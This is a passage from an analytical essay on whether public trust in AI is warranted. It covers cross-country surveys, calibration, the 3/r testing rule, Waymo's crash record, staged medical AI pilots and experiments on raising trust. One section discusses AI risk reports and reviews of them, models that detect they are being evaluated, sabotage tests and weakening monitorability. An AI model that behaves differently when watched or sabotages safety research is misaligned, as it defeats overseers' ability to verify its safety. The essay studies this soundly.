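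Part of the gap comes from how pollsters report it. The 76% includes everyone who was at least "somewhat willing" to trust AI. India's average of 5.2 is close to "somewhat willing", and Britain's 3.9 is close to "neither willing nor unwilling". So the typical Indian respondent was mildly favourable and the typical British one was neutral, a real difference but less dramatic than 76% against 42%.

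The samples also differed in education, with 87% of Indian respondents holding a university degree compared with 50% of British respondents. The gaps between countries remained when Gillespie and colleagues controlled for age and education, but statistical controls can't account for the opinions of people who never answer online surveys. The Indian figure is therefore a better description of educated Indians with internet access than of the country as a whole.

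Indians expected more benefit from AI and had more faith in the safeguards than Britons or Americans did, but the row for risks shows that they rated its risks no higher. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that people in some countries give higher ratings to whatever a survey asks about.

Greater benefits could justify greater willingness to rely on the same tool. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI may be more useful where it fills a gap, such as a shortage of doctors. Suppose two patients have a symptom checker that is right 80% of the time, and a wrong answer would do either of them a harm of 9. One can see a doctor this afternoon, so a correct answer adds a benefit of only 1. Her threshold is 0.9, and she should ignore the checker. The other has no doctor within reach. If a correct answer is worth 6 to him, his threshold is 9/15, or 0.6, and he should use it.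 Both patients could have the same accurate belief about the checker and still give different answers to a survey about willingness to rely on it. Some of the difference between India and Britain may arise in this way, and that part would not reflect a mistake by people in either country.

Confidence in institutions is the other likely explanation. In the statistical model that Gillespie and colleagues fitted to the whole survey, the strongest predictor of trust was a combination of belief in current safeguards and confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI. A rise of one standard deviation in this factor went with a rise of 0.62 standard deviations in trust. They warn that such a survey can't establish causes, and people who like AI may simply think well of everything connected with it. Even if confidence in institutions does produce trust in AI, that trust is warranted only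 if the institutions catch faults. Most respondents were unaware of any law or policy that applied to AI, so few can have been judging how well the rules worked.

Trust in AI may partly reflect how trusting people are in general. Lee and See describe research finding that Americans trusted other people more than Japanese respondents did, and that differences in social trust between countries accounted for over 64% of the variation in internet adoption. In the Melbourne survey, Japan had almost the lowest trust in AI of the 47 countries.

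The Tony Blair Institute, which quotes the 76% figure, links the greater trust in emerging economies to framing, because people there hear about AI as a chance for their country to advance, not as a threat to jobs. If framing is the cause, this trust would fail the test for justified trust that Jacovi and colleagues propose, since a government can change how it talks about AI without changing any system.

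Willingness to trust AI also seems to depend more on the country than on the task. Gillespie and colleagues asked each person about one randomly chosen kind of AI. Average willingness to trust ranged only from 42% for AI in human resources to 52% for AI in healthcare, while across countries it ranged from 25% to 79%. These tasks differ a great deal in what can go wrong and who would notice. If people were mostly judging reliability, we would expect the task to matter more.

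The test requires a change, so comparing countries at one moment cannot replace it. The closest available evidence comes from 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, and again at the end of 2024. By then AI had become far more capable, and the share of employees using it at work had risen from 54% to 67%. Yet the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%. The researchers think experience made people more aware of AI's limitations. They may be right, and if people had trusted AI too much in 2022, a fall would be an improvement. But people may also have understood "AI" to mean different systems in 2024, and each survey used a new sample.

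People's stated trust may not predict their behaviour. Everett and colleagues describe a cross-cultural study in which participants said they trusted moral advice from AI less than advice from humans, but changed their judgements about as much after hearing one as the other.

A better comparison would give people in India and Britain the same task, in their own languages, with a tool of known accuracy. The researchers would then make the tool less accurate and see who noticed. If Indians started with more trust but lost it just as quickly when the tool failed, their trust would be at least as warranted as the Britons', and the difference in starting levels would matter much less.

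### Whether calibration is the right goal

Researchers have tried to calibrate people's trust in machines since the 1980s without agreeing on the goal. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) found no single definition of appropriate trust and frequent confusion between trust and reliance. A 1994 experiment described in the review shows why this confusion matters. Information about an expert system helped users judge its reliability but had little effect on whether they took its advice.

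Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, go further and argue that calibration is often the wrong goal. They begin with how researchers measure it, often by counting how many times users agree with an AI system and follow its predictions.

Comparing how often users agree with a system to how often it is right can be misleading. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations and 80 are right. A careful user accepts those 80 and rejects the other 20. A careless user also accepts 80 but picks them at random, so on average accepts 16 wrong recommendations and rejects 16 right ones. Both users agree with the system 80% of the time, which matches its accuracy, but only the careful user can tell right recommendations from wrong ones. To detect that difference, a researcher has to look at which recommendations each user accepts. Agreement also may not involve trust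 at all, since some users will have reached the same answer on their own.

Better measurement would solve that problem, but Benk and Sokol have a deeper objection, which is that well-calibrated trust in a correct tool can still lead to harm. They describe a hiker who reaches a fork in a foggy trail as a storm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, but the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. Distance was the wrong thing to ask about, and waiting or turning back might have been better than either path.

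Benk and Sokol distinguish "small-world" problems, where people know the options and their possible consequences, from "large-world" problems, where they don't. The threshold formula is suited to small worlds because it needs values for *p*, *B* and *H*, and in a large world nobody may be able to say what it would mean for the system to "work". The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped develop the theory behind such calculations, thought it "ridiculous" to apply it to large worlds. An AI adviser can also change what its users want, and so change the standard for judging its advice.

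Even in a small world, people have more choices than to trust or refuse. The father gains 0.7 per use on average from the app with *p* = 0.97. If he could instead phone a pharmacist who always knows the dose, and we subtract 0.2 for the time and trouble, he would gain 0.8. Phoning would then be his best option, but a researcher who recorded only whether he followed the app would count it as distrust of a good system.

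Calibration is still useful for tasks that have a right answer, such as reading a dose from a label, and many of the narrow tasks that governments want to automate are of this kind. Benk and Sokol accept this but object to using calibration as a general standard. Calibration is harder to assess for chatbots, because people ask them about almost anything. If someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a job, researchers can check whether it described the notice period correctly and whether the person's trust in it on that point is warranted, but they have no accuracy figure to compare with the person's trust in the advice as a whole.

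Benk and Sokol would judge decisions like that by the process, including whether the person considered the right goals and options and chose a sensible way to decide. They admit this is hard to accept when things go badly, since most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success.

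## Whether reliability can be proven before people use a system

All the calculations so far assumed that someone knows how often a system works. Before a system has users, that figure has to come from tests, but some failures are so rare, or depend so much on real conditions, that nobody will see them until many people use the system. The best argument for building trust early is that if people won't use systems they don't trust, a society that insists on proof first may never get that proof.

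Whether tests can supply the proof depends mostly on how rare the failures are.

### How many tests it takes

Suppose that the translation app misreads a fraction *r* of medicine labels, and that each label is an independent test. The chance that the app reads one label correctly is 1 − *r*, so the chance that it reads *n* in a row correctly is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no mistakes wants to rule out a failure rate of *r* or worse. By the usual standard of 95% confidence, an app that bad should have at most a 5% chance of passing:

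(1 − *r*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *r*). The top of this fraction is about −3, and when *r* is small the bottom is close to −*r*, so the number of tests needed is roughly

*n* = 3/*r*.

To show that the app misreads fewer than one label in 100, the tester needs it to read about 300 labels without a mistake. To show that it misreads fewer than one in 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000. A small company could run either test before selling anything, so the argument for early trust fails for a task like this. Tests can show that the app is reliable, as long as the test labels resemble the ones in people's kitchens.

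Deaths on the road are much rarer. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. As *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains, they used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and arrived at 275 million miles without a death, matching 3/*r*. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need more than twelve years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show that the cars were safe enough before they went on sale.

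Cars that are much safer than the drivers they would replace can also fail the test. Over 275 million miles, drivers with that death rate would be involved in about three deaths. Cars with an 82% lower rate would still average about half a death, which gives them a 42% chance of at least one death and therefore of failing. After one death, the distance needed to pass rises to about 435 million miles.

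Testers can get an answer sooner by counting crashes, which are more common than deaths. Bishop (2016), a safety engineer, suggested this in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply to the RAND report, because seat belts and air bags will still stop most crashes from killing anyone. Bishop estimated from RAND's graph that about a million miles would be enough, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. The test is practical, but it is informative about deaths only if driverless cars' crashes are about as deadly as human drivers' crashes. A car that rarely crashed, but didn't brake when it did, could pass the test and still kill more people.

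### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has driven almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, and that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) gives the difference as 841 crashes. Together these figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

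The figures are Waymo's own, but an independent study supports them. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes the study, which was done by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a group funded by American insurers. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complains that crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Problems with the data might change the 68% figure somewhat, but the data would have to be very wrong for Waymo's cars to have a higher crash rate than human drivers.

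Waymo may not have prevented as many as 841 crashes. The figure would be right only if every ride replaced the same journey by an ordinary car, but some passengers would have taken a bus or stayed at home.

Waymo's cars have not yet driven far enough, however, to prove that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Human drivers average 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or about three over the distance Waymo has covered. Even with no deaths, Waymo would fall slightly short of the 275 million miles needed. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) is encouraging because serious crashes cause most deaths, but I don't consider it proof.

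Any such total depends on two further assumptions. The first is that 1.09, the average rate for all American roads, is a fair comparison for Waymo's cars. They drive only in certain places, where the rate may be higher or lower. The second is that no software update made the cars more dangerous, because only then does it make sense to add up the miles driven by different versions.

The record also covers some conditions much better than others. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from its freeways. Sataua reported that several cars had driven into a closed construction zone and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway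 rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets.

An average can hide a problem in a small part of the data. Freeways were a fairly small part of Waymo's business, and the company had opened them in only five of its 13 areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Suppose, as an invented example, that a fleet drove 5% of its miles on freeways and crashed twice as often as human drivers there, but 92% less often on other roads. If human drivers crashed equally often on both, the fleet would still have about 82% fewer crashes overall. Nothing suggests that Waymo's freeway record is that bad, but the 82% average doesn't rule it out. An average can also hide differences between cities, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception to the insurers'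 average.

California's regulators saw cars doing something plainly dangerous and stopped them without waiting for enough injuries to make a statistical case. Counting crashes leaves out this kind of evidence of dangerous behavior.

Few Americans ride in driverless cars, so the public has had little chance to adjust its trust in response to any of this. The freeway ban offers a way to test whether riders' trust is warranted. Pollsters could compare riders' confidence in freeway trips with their confidence in city trips, before and after November. If riders were following the evidence, their confidence in freeway trips should have fallen more than their confidence in city trips.

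### Why general-purpose models are harder to prove

Failures of a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT or Claude are harder to identify than car crashes. The model answers medical questions, writes software and sends emails, so it has no single failure rate and sometimes no agreed definition of failure. These models are also used on such a large scale that even a low failure rate can mean many failures. An evaluator who runs 3,000 tests without a failure can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, but a model that carries out ten million tasks a day could still fail nearly 10,000 times a day.

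For the most serious failures, developers have to argue from indirect evidence. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. It argued, among other things, that the models probably lacked strong abilities to act in secret, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm if the company was wrong.

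METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

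So METR gave a favourable verdict on the risk without finding the models trustworthy. Similarly, parents might think a new driver is safe because the car cannot go faster than 20 miles an hour, but they would have learned little about the driver and would need to reconsider when they bought a faster car. AI companies keep releasing more capable models, so the argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited has to be made again for each one and will eventually fail.

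The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. METR had much better access for a second assessment, of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but said the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. This time readers could not see much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. The public therefore had a better-informed evaluator to rely on, but still could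 not check the evidence itself.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the science is not yet ready to support the audits of AI companies that people are discussing. No settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or taught them to do well on the tests. An auditor can confirm that a company ran a test, but that is of limited use if nobody knows what passing it means.

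Models may also detect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute in December 2026, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The 3/*r* rule assumes that a system behaves the same in tests as in use. If it doesn't, a million clean results put a limit on its failure rate in tests but not in use. Regulators met this problem when Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. Repeating the same test would never have revealed how much the cars polluted on the road.

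Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves worse when it thinks nobody is testing it. A model that always suspected a test, even in real use, would have no reason to behave differently in the two settings. The danger comes from models that can tell tests from real use, so Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) measured that ability in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They also placed four models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research. In later tests of this kind, two newer Anthropic models made no spontaneous attempt at sabotage. UK AISI called this encouraging but could not rule out that the models behaved well because they knew they were being evaluated.

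"Proven trustworthy" means something different for each kind of system. A company can prove before release that an app reads labels accurately. Waymo has shown through use that its cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the roads where the cars mostly operate, and it may show the same for deaths after hundreds of millions more miles. For general-purpose models, nobody yet knows what evidence would prove that they will not cause a catastrophe, and more use will not provide that evidence if even one failure would be too harmful to risk.

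### Widening use in stages

After running all the tests it can, a developer can use staged deployment, releasing a system to a few people under close supervision and letting more people use it as evidence accumulates. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, describes how Waymo limited its deployment by location. Its first cars carried safety drivers and stayed inside a marked area of suburban Phoenix, which had new roads on a grid and reliable sunshine. Skorburg contrasts this with AI agents, which companies have released to the public with wide abilities and much less reliability.

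Medicine can use stages too. Suppose a state lets an AI system prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of skin creams. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a doctor reviews each decision after it is made. After that, a doctor checks a weekly sample.

The 3/*r* rule shows what each stage can establish. If the doctor finds no serious mistake in the first 100 prescriptions, the state can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3%. If there are still none after 500, that bound falls to about 0.6%. This is probably good enough for a skin cream. But a rate below 0.6% could still mean one serious mistake in 200 patients, which is far too many for a drug that could kill someone, so using the same schedule for that drug would be reckless.

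Weekly samples are better at catching common faults than rare ones. Suppose the system later writes 1,000 prescriptions a week, a doctor checks 50 of them, and an update causes mistakes in 1% of cases. The doctor has about a 40% chance of seeing a mistake in the first week and needs about six weeks for a 95% chance. By then about 60 patients have had the wrong prescription. This assumes the doctor recognises every mistake, but human overseers often approve bad recommendations.

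A company called Doctronic is running a pilot in Utah that uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. How much the pilot can show about the AI's reliability depends on how its organisers count the cases that doctors check. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that it covers 191 drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says that doctors check the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the American law firm Dinsmore, instead says that doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, followed by a random sample of about 10%. If the 250 are patients in total, doctors would check fewer than two renewals for each drug, on average, before the prescriptions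 went out. Even with the next 1,000 included, they would check only six or seven, and could easily miss a fault that occasionally affected one drug. With 250 for each class, they could be fairly sure of finding any mistake that affected more than about 1.2% of renewals in that class.

A staged release also needs a rule, agreed in advance, for when to stop. Otherwise a company can treat each failure as something to fix before the next stage, and the trial can only end in wider use.

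Staged release is harder for AI agents because it works only if someone can see the failures. Companies increasingly use one AI model to watch another and block harmful actions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. If that continues, developers will learn less from a small, cautious release of an agent than they do now.

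### Agreeing to a trial without trusting the system

People can use a system without trusting that it works. Advocates of early trust are therefore wrong to argue that, because evidence requires use, it also requires trust. For example, a volunteer in the first trial of a new drug knows that nobody can say whether it works, and may even doubt that it will. The volunteer takes part because doctors are watching, the trial will pay for any injury, and anyone can leave.

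This is informed consent, which is permission from someone who understands the risk and is free to refuse. Unlike trust, consent does not involve an expectation that the system will do what matters to you. Safeguards compensate for much of that missing expectation by reducing the harm from a failure, which lowers the probability of success needed for taking part to make sense. In the earlier example, where a failure does nine times as much harm as a success does good, the required probability falls from 90% to 50% if a doctor catches eight out of nine bad prescriptions before they reach the pharmacy.

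Volunteers still have to trust that the doctor checks the prescriptions and that the company will pay if it has promised to. But people have long experience of doctors and can judge them better than they can judge new software. A government that wants volunteers would do better to strengthen these safeguards than to advertise the AI.

Consent also depends on what the organisers tell patients. Doctronic has to tell them that they are dealing with an AI system, which is necessary but doesn't tell them that the system is on trial or how often it has been wrong so far. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes the scheme as "safely delegating these repetitive tasks to AI", but the pilot was supposed to find out whether the delegation was safe. Patients who believe this description are relying on a result that does not exist yet,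 which makes their consent less meaningful.

Some people put at risk by a trial cannot consent to it. Pedestrians who share the street with Waymo's cars, unlike its passengers, have not chosen to take part. In 2023, a robotaxi from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Trials that put bystanders at risk need permission from a public authority acting for them, stricter limits at the start, and compensation that doesn't depend on having signed a form. The same applies when a welfare office tests software on claimants, unless they can ask for a human decision without losing anything.

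Supporters of early trust can rightly reply that few people volunteer for something they distrust, but a trial may not need many. The imagined acne trial reaches its last stage after 500 patients, and Yam and colleagues found that 30% of American adults were comfortable with AI in diagnosis and treatment, which leaves plenty of people to ask. Waymo needed far more than 500 customers and found enough in a small minority of the population.

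A more serious difficulty is that volunteers differ from everyone else. They are likely to be younger and more at ease with technology, and they may describe their symptoms in ways the software handles well. If older patients avoid a trial, its results provide little evidence of how well the system works for them, however many other people join. Organisers can recruit through family doctors, offer help in other languages and pay people for their time. If older patients still refuse, the organisers should report that they don't know how the system performs for this group, and keep a human doctor available.

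Distrust therefore slows the collection of some evidence, and for very rare failures the delay could be long. But a system can earn a wider release without people trusting it at the start. Waymo's early passengers rode with a safety driver. People who ride in its cars in a city today can judge them on evidence from 270 million miles, though there is much less evidence about freeway rides.

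## What experiments show about ways of raising trust

Researchers have tested many of the methods that governments and companies use to raise trust in AI. Most of these studies measured only whether trust went up. Few varied how good the AI was, so most can't directly show whether the added trust was warranted, meaning that it would fall if the system got worse.

### Explanations and confident language

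Chatbots often explain their answers, and a good explanation ought to help readers notice when an answer is wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this with 301 adults in the United States. Each participant read 40 answers from a language model and estimated how likely each was to be right. Some read answers to multiple-choice exam questions from GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, while others read answers to trivia questions from a version of GPT-4o.

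A language model assigns a probability to each answer it might give. Users don't normally see this probability, but researchers can use it to measure the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues compared how well the models' confidence and their readers' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. They measured how often a randomly chosen right answer got more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. The models' confidence scored 75% to 78%, and the readers' scored 59% to 60%. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about likely mistakes, but the models' explanations conveyed little of it.

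In further experiments, the researchers had the models write explanations of different lengths that sounded sure, somewhat sure or unsure. People believed answers more when the explanations sounded surer. They also believed long explanations more than short ones, although the extra text didn't help them spot mistakes. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% when the model gave only its answer and how sure it was, which is no real difference. A company could therefore win unwarranted trust by making its chatbot wordier.

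The wording can also help people if it matches the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated a chatbot whose answers expressed uncertainty only when its internal confidence was low. They did this by keeping only the ratings of answers whose wording happened to match that confidence. In those ratings, people's confidence followed the model's accuracy more closely, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

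However, their own answers to the exam questions did not improve. Most participants knew little about the subjects, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. A warning that an answer is doubtful is more useful to someone who can check another source, such as a pharmacist.

These models are now old, and the researchers deliberately included many questions that were hard for them, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People may overrate today's chatbots by less. The effect of length seems more likely to persist because it depends on how people read, but it needs retesting on current models.

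According to Everett and colleagues, the evidence is mixed on whether explaining how a system works raises trust. Mixed results need not count against explanations, since an explanation that exposes bad reasoning should lower trust.

### Education

In seven studies reported in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025), people who knew less about AI were usually more receptive to it. Many people expect the opposite. All 36 executives whom Tully and colleagues surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

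In one study, 234 American undergraduates took a 25-question test about AI, then said how they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (handing in its work unchanged). Students who got ten more answers right rated their use about half a point lower on average. 42% of the students failed a check of whether they were reading the questions, but leaving them out did not change the conclusion. In a separate study of 401 online workers, those who knew less about AI reported using it more over the previous six months.

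Tully and colleagues think that AI seems more magical to people who don't know how it works. Less knowledgeable people rated AI as less capable and feared it more, so their enthusiasm can't be due to thinking AI is more capable or fearing it less. In the last study, the researchers randomly assigned 1,006 participants to judge either tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as a sense of humour, or tasks that need only things like logic. Less knowledgeable people were keener than more knowledgeable people on AI for the first kind of task, but less keen on it for the second.

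People who knew more about AI distinguished more sharply between tasks. This could mean their trust was well placed, although the study did not test whether AI was better at the tasks they preferred to give it.

Tully and colleagues measured what people already knew about AI and did not teach them anything, so their findings don't show that teaching people about AI makes them less keen on it. Willingness to use AI is also different from trust. A student may think a chatbot's essay is good but refuse to hand it in because they consider that cheating.

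However, a survey of 934 adults in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (Lai, Ran and colleagues, 2026) found that those with higher AI literacy trusted generative AI more. The sample was young and well educated, and it excluded anyone who had never heard of the technology. Like the studies by Tully and colleagues, the survey shows only a correlation, so it may be that people who trust AI are more likely to learn about it.

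A government therefore can't count on AI courses to raise trust. A better measure of a course is whether it helps people catch more of a chatbot's mistakes while still accepting its correct answers. Researchers could test this by randomly choosing who takes the course first and giving everyone the same mix of right and wrong answers to judge.

Tully and colleagues draw a different lesson for business, suggesting that companies may benefit from marketing AI to people who know less about it and playing up its apparent magic. Longoni wrote in an earlier abstract, *Lower artificial intelligence literacy predicts greater AI receptivity*, that "maintaining an aura of magic around AI could be beneficial for adoption". This approach might well sell products, but it would win over the people least able to notice when a product fails.

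### Familiarity

Unlike surveys, experiments can show whether using AI makes people like it, because researchers choose who sees a system at work. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed that people can turn against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it does better than humans on average. Everett and colleagues report that trust falls quickly after errors, especially on tasks that people consider easy.

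Familiarity can therefore lower trust, sometimes rightly, but people may also overreact to a mistake. A chatbot that miscounts the letters in a word may still be good at summarising a contract, and someone who gives up on it after the first mistake loses a useful tool.

American polls also suggest that people can use AI more without trusting it more. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports on a Quinnipiac University survey of 1,397 adults, in which the share using AI for research had risen from 37% to 51%, but only 21% trusted the results. But people who don't trust AI do not always check its answers. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that more than a quarter of 1,501 adults polled in May 2026 had acted on an AI answer without checking it in the past week. The polls asked different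 questions, but together they suggest that lower trust does little to protect people from bad answers when they are in a hurry.

### Examples of AI doing good

The Tony Blair Institute advises ministers to talk about particular uses of AI that people care about. A poll in September 2026 seemed to support this. Scribner (2026) reported in the Axios news article *5 ways AI is winning over the skeptics* that trust in AI among 1,522 American adults rose from 41% to 55% after they saw 65 real examples of its benefits. The examples included a Johns Hopkins system that cut deaths from sepsis by about 20% and a tool that flagged more than 130,000 veterans at risk.

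The polling company Morning Consult ran the survey and probably commissioned it too, since Scribner mentions no outside client. The company has a commercial interest in the subject. IDFA's *Kyle Dropp*, a profile of Morning Consult's co-founder, says he leads the company's research, including its relationships with Fortune 500 companies and trade associations. Another of the company's publications, Laughlin's *The AI Trust Report*, calls consumer distrust "a growing threat to the AI industry".

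The bigger problem is that every example was positive, and Scribner doesn't mention a comparison group that saw no examples or saw some failures. Anyone who has just read 65 success stories can guess which answer the pollster wants. The increase may also fade. Laughlin reports that Americans are becoming more negative about AI even as they recognise its practical benefits, so good examples evidently aren't enough to secure trust outside a survey.

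The figures are also hard to reconcile with how people feel about medical AI when they haven't just been shown a success. People can be impressed by one cancer tool and still not want AI in their doctor's surgery. Scribner lists an AI tool that spotted pancreatic cancer up to three years before diagnosis among the most persuasive examples. But in the survey by Yam and colleagues three months earlier, most adults were uncomfortable with AI for tasks like diagnosis, and about half thought AI would worsen the relationship between patients and doctors.

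Someone who learns that the Johns Hopkins system saves lives has good reason to trust it. But the poll measured trust in AI generally, so the 14-point rise also covered systems the examples didn't mention. A better experiment would show some people a mixture of successes and failures, then ask everyone which of several new systems they would use.

### Admitting the use of AI

Disclosing AI use can lower trust in the person who discloses it. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, investors and hiring managers. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading, and that clients trusted graphic designers 20% less after a similar admission. Schilke and Reimann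 argue that trust falls because people expect human effort in this kind of work and see work done with AI as less legitimate.

Schilke and Reimann found that the loss of trust was smaller among people who thought AI was accurate, but it did not disappear. So trust depended partly on how good people believed the AI to be, though not necessarily on how good it was. A student who hears only that a professor used AI to grade doesn't know whether the grades were fair, so a professor who checked every grade could lose as much trust as one who checked none.

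This gives people a reason to hide their AI use. But Schilke and Reimann warn in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025) that trust can fall furthest when someone else exposes the secret. Suppose a professor loses 16 points of trust by admitting AI use and 24 by being exposed (the second figure is invented). The professor then loses less trust on average by hiding it, as long as the chance of exposure is below two-thirds. In this example, a rule requiring disclosure would need a high detection rate to work through reputation alone. Otherwise, it would need a further penalty for people who break it.

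The amount of detail in a disclosure may also affect trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust* (2026) reports an experiment in which readers trusted a news article less when it came with a detailed account of how journalists had used AI, but a one-line notice did not lower trust. Both notices made readers check sources more often, especially the detailed one, and about two-thirds of participants still preferred the detailed version. A publisher that wanted only trust would choose the one-line notice, but readers who check sources can better judge which articles deserve trust.

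Saying that a human was involved doesn't always help either. Glessmer (2025) quotes a study by Shekar and colleagues in which people rated medical answers from AI as equal to or better than doctors' answers, especially when the AI's answers were accurate. They still trusted answers more when a doctor's name was attached. A label saying that AI had assisted the doctor didn't significantly improve ratings, so hospitals shouldn't assume that it will reassure patients. The label also doesn't show whether the doctor checked the answer.

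### Candour about risks and uncertainty

The best evidence on candour comes from research on vaccines and official statistics. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports preregistered experiments, in which the researchers committed to an analysis plan in advance, with more than 13,000 people, half Danish and half American. Some read vague, reassuring messages about a vaccine, while others read open accounts of its good or bad features.

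People who learned about the drawbacks were less willing to be vaccinated but trusted the health authorities more. The vague messages did no better at raising acceptance, so a government could not avoid the drop in willingness by being vague. Those messages also lowered trust and made people more receptive to conspiracy theories.

Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* argues that openness protects long-term trust, which health authorities will need in the next crisis. This is plausible, but the experiments measured people's reactions to a message, not their behaviour in a later crisis. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a survey of 763 people hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines, provides some evidence of lasting resentment. Almost 35% said that scientists' and politicians' communication had made them more sceptical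 of vaccines in general. Most of these people blamed communication they couldn't understand, and 61% felt that important information was missing. However, they were explaining their attitudes after the event, and some may have been sceptical already.

Balanced messages may not reduce trust. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes a randomised trial from April 2021 in which British adults read either a persuasive message about COVID-19 vaccines or a balanced one. Overall, participants trusted the balanced message no less, and those with neutral or negative views of the vaccine trusted it slightly more. Messages about nuclear power produced similar results. A government hoping to win over AI sceptics might therefore do better with a balanced message than a persuasive one.

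Candour can also mean admitting how uncertain a figure is. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. Participants read short texts about statistics such as British unemployment. Some saw only a single figure, others also saw a range, and others read a sentence saying the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

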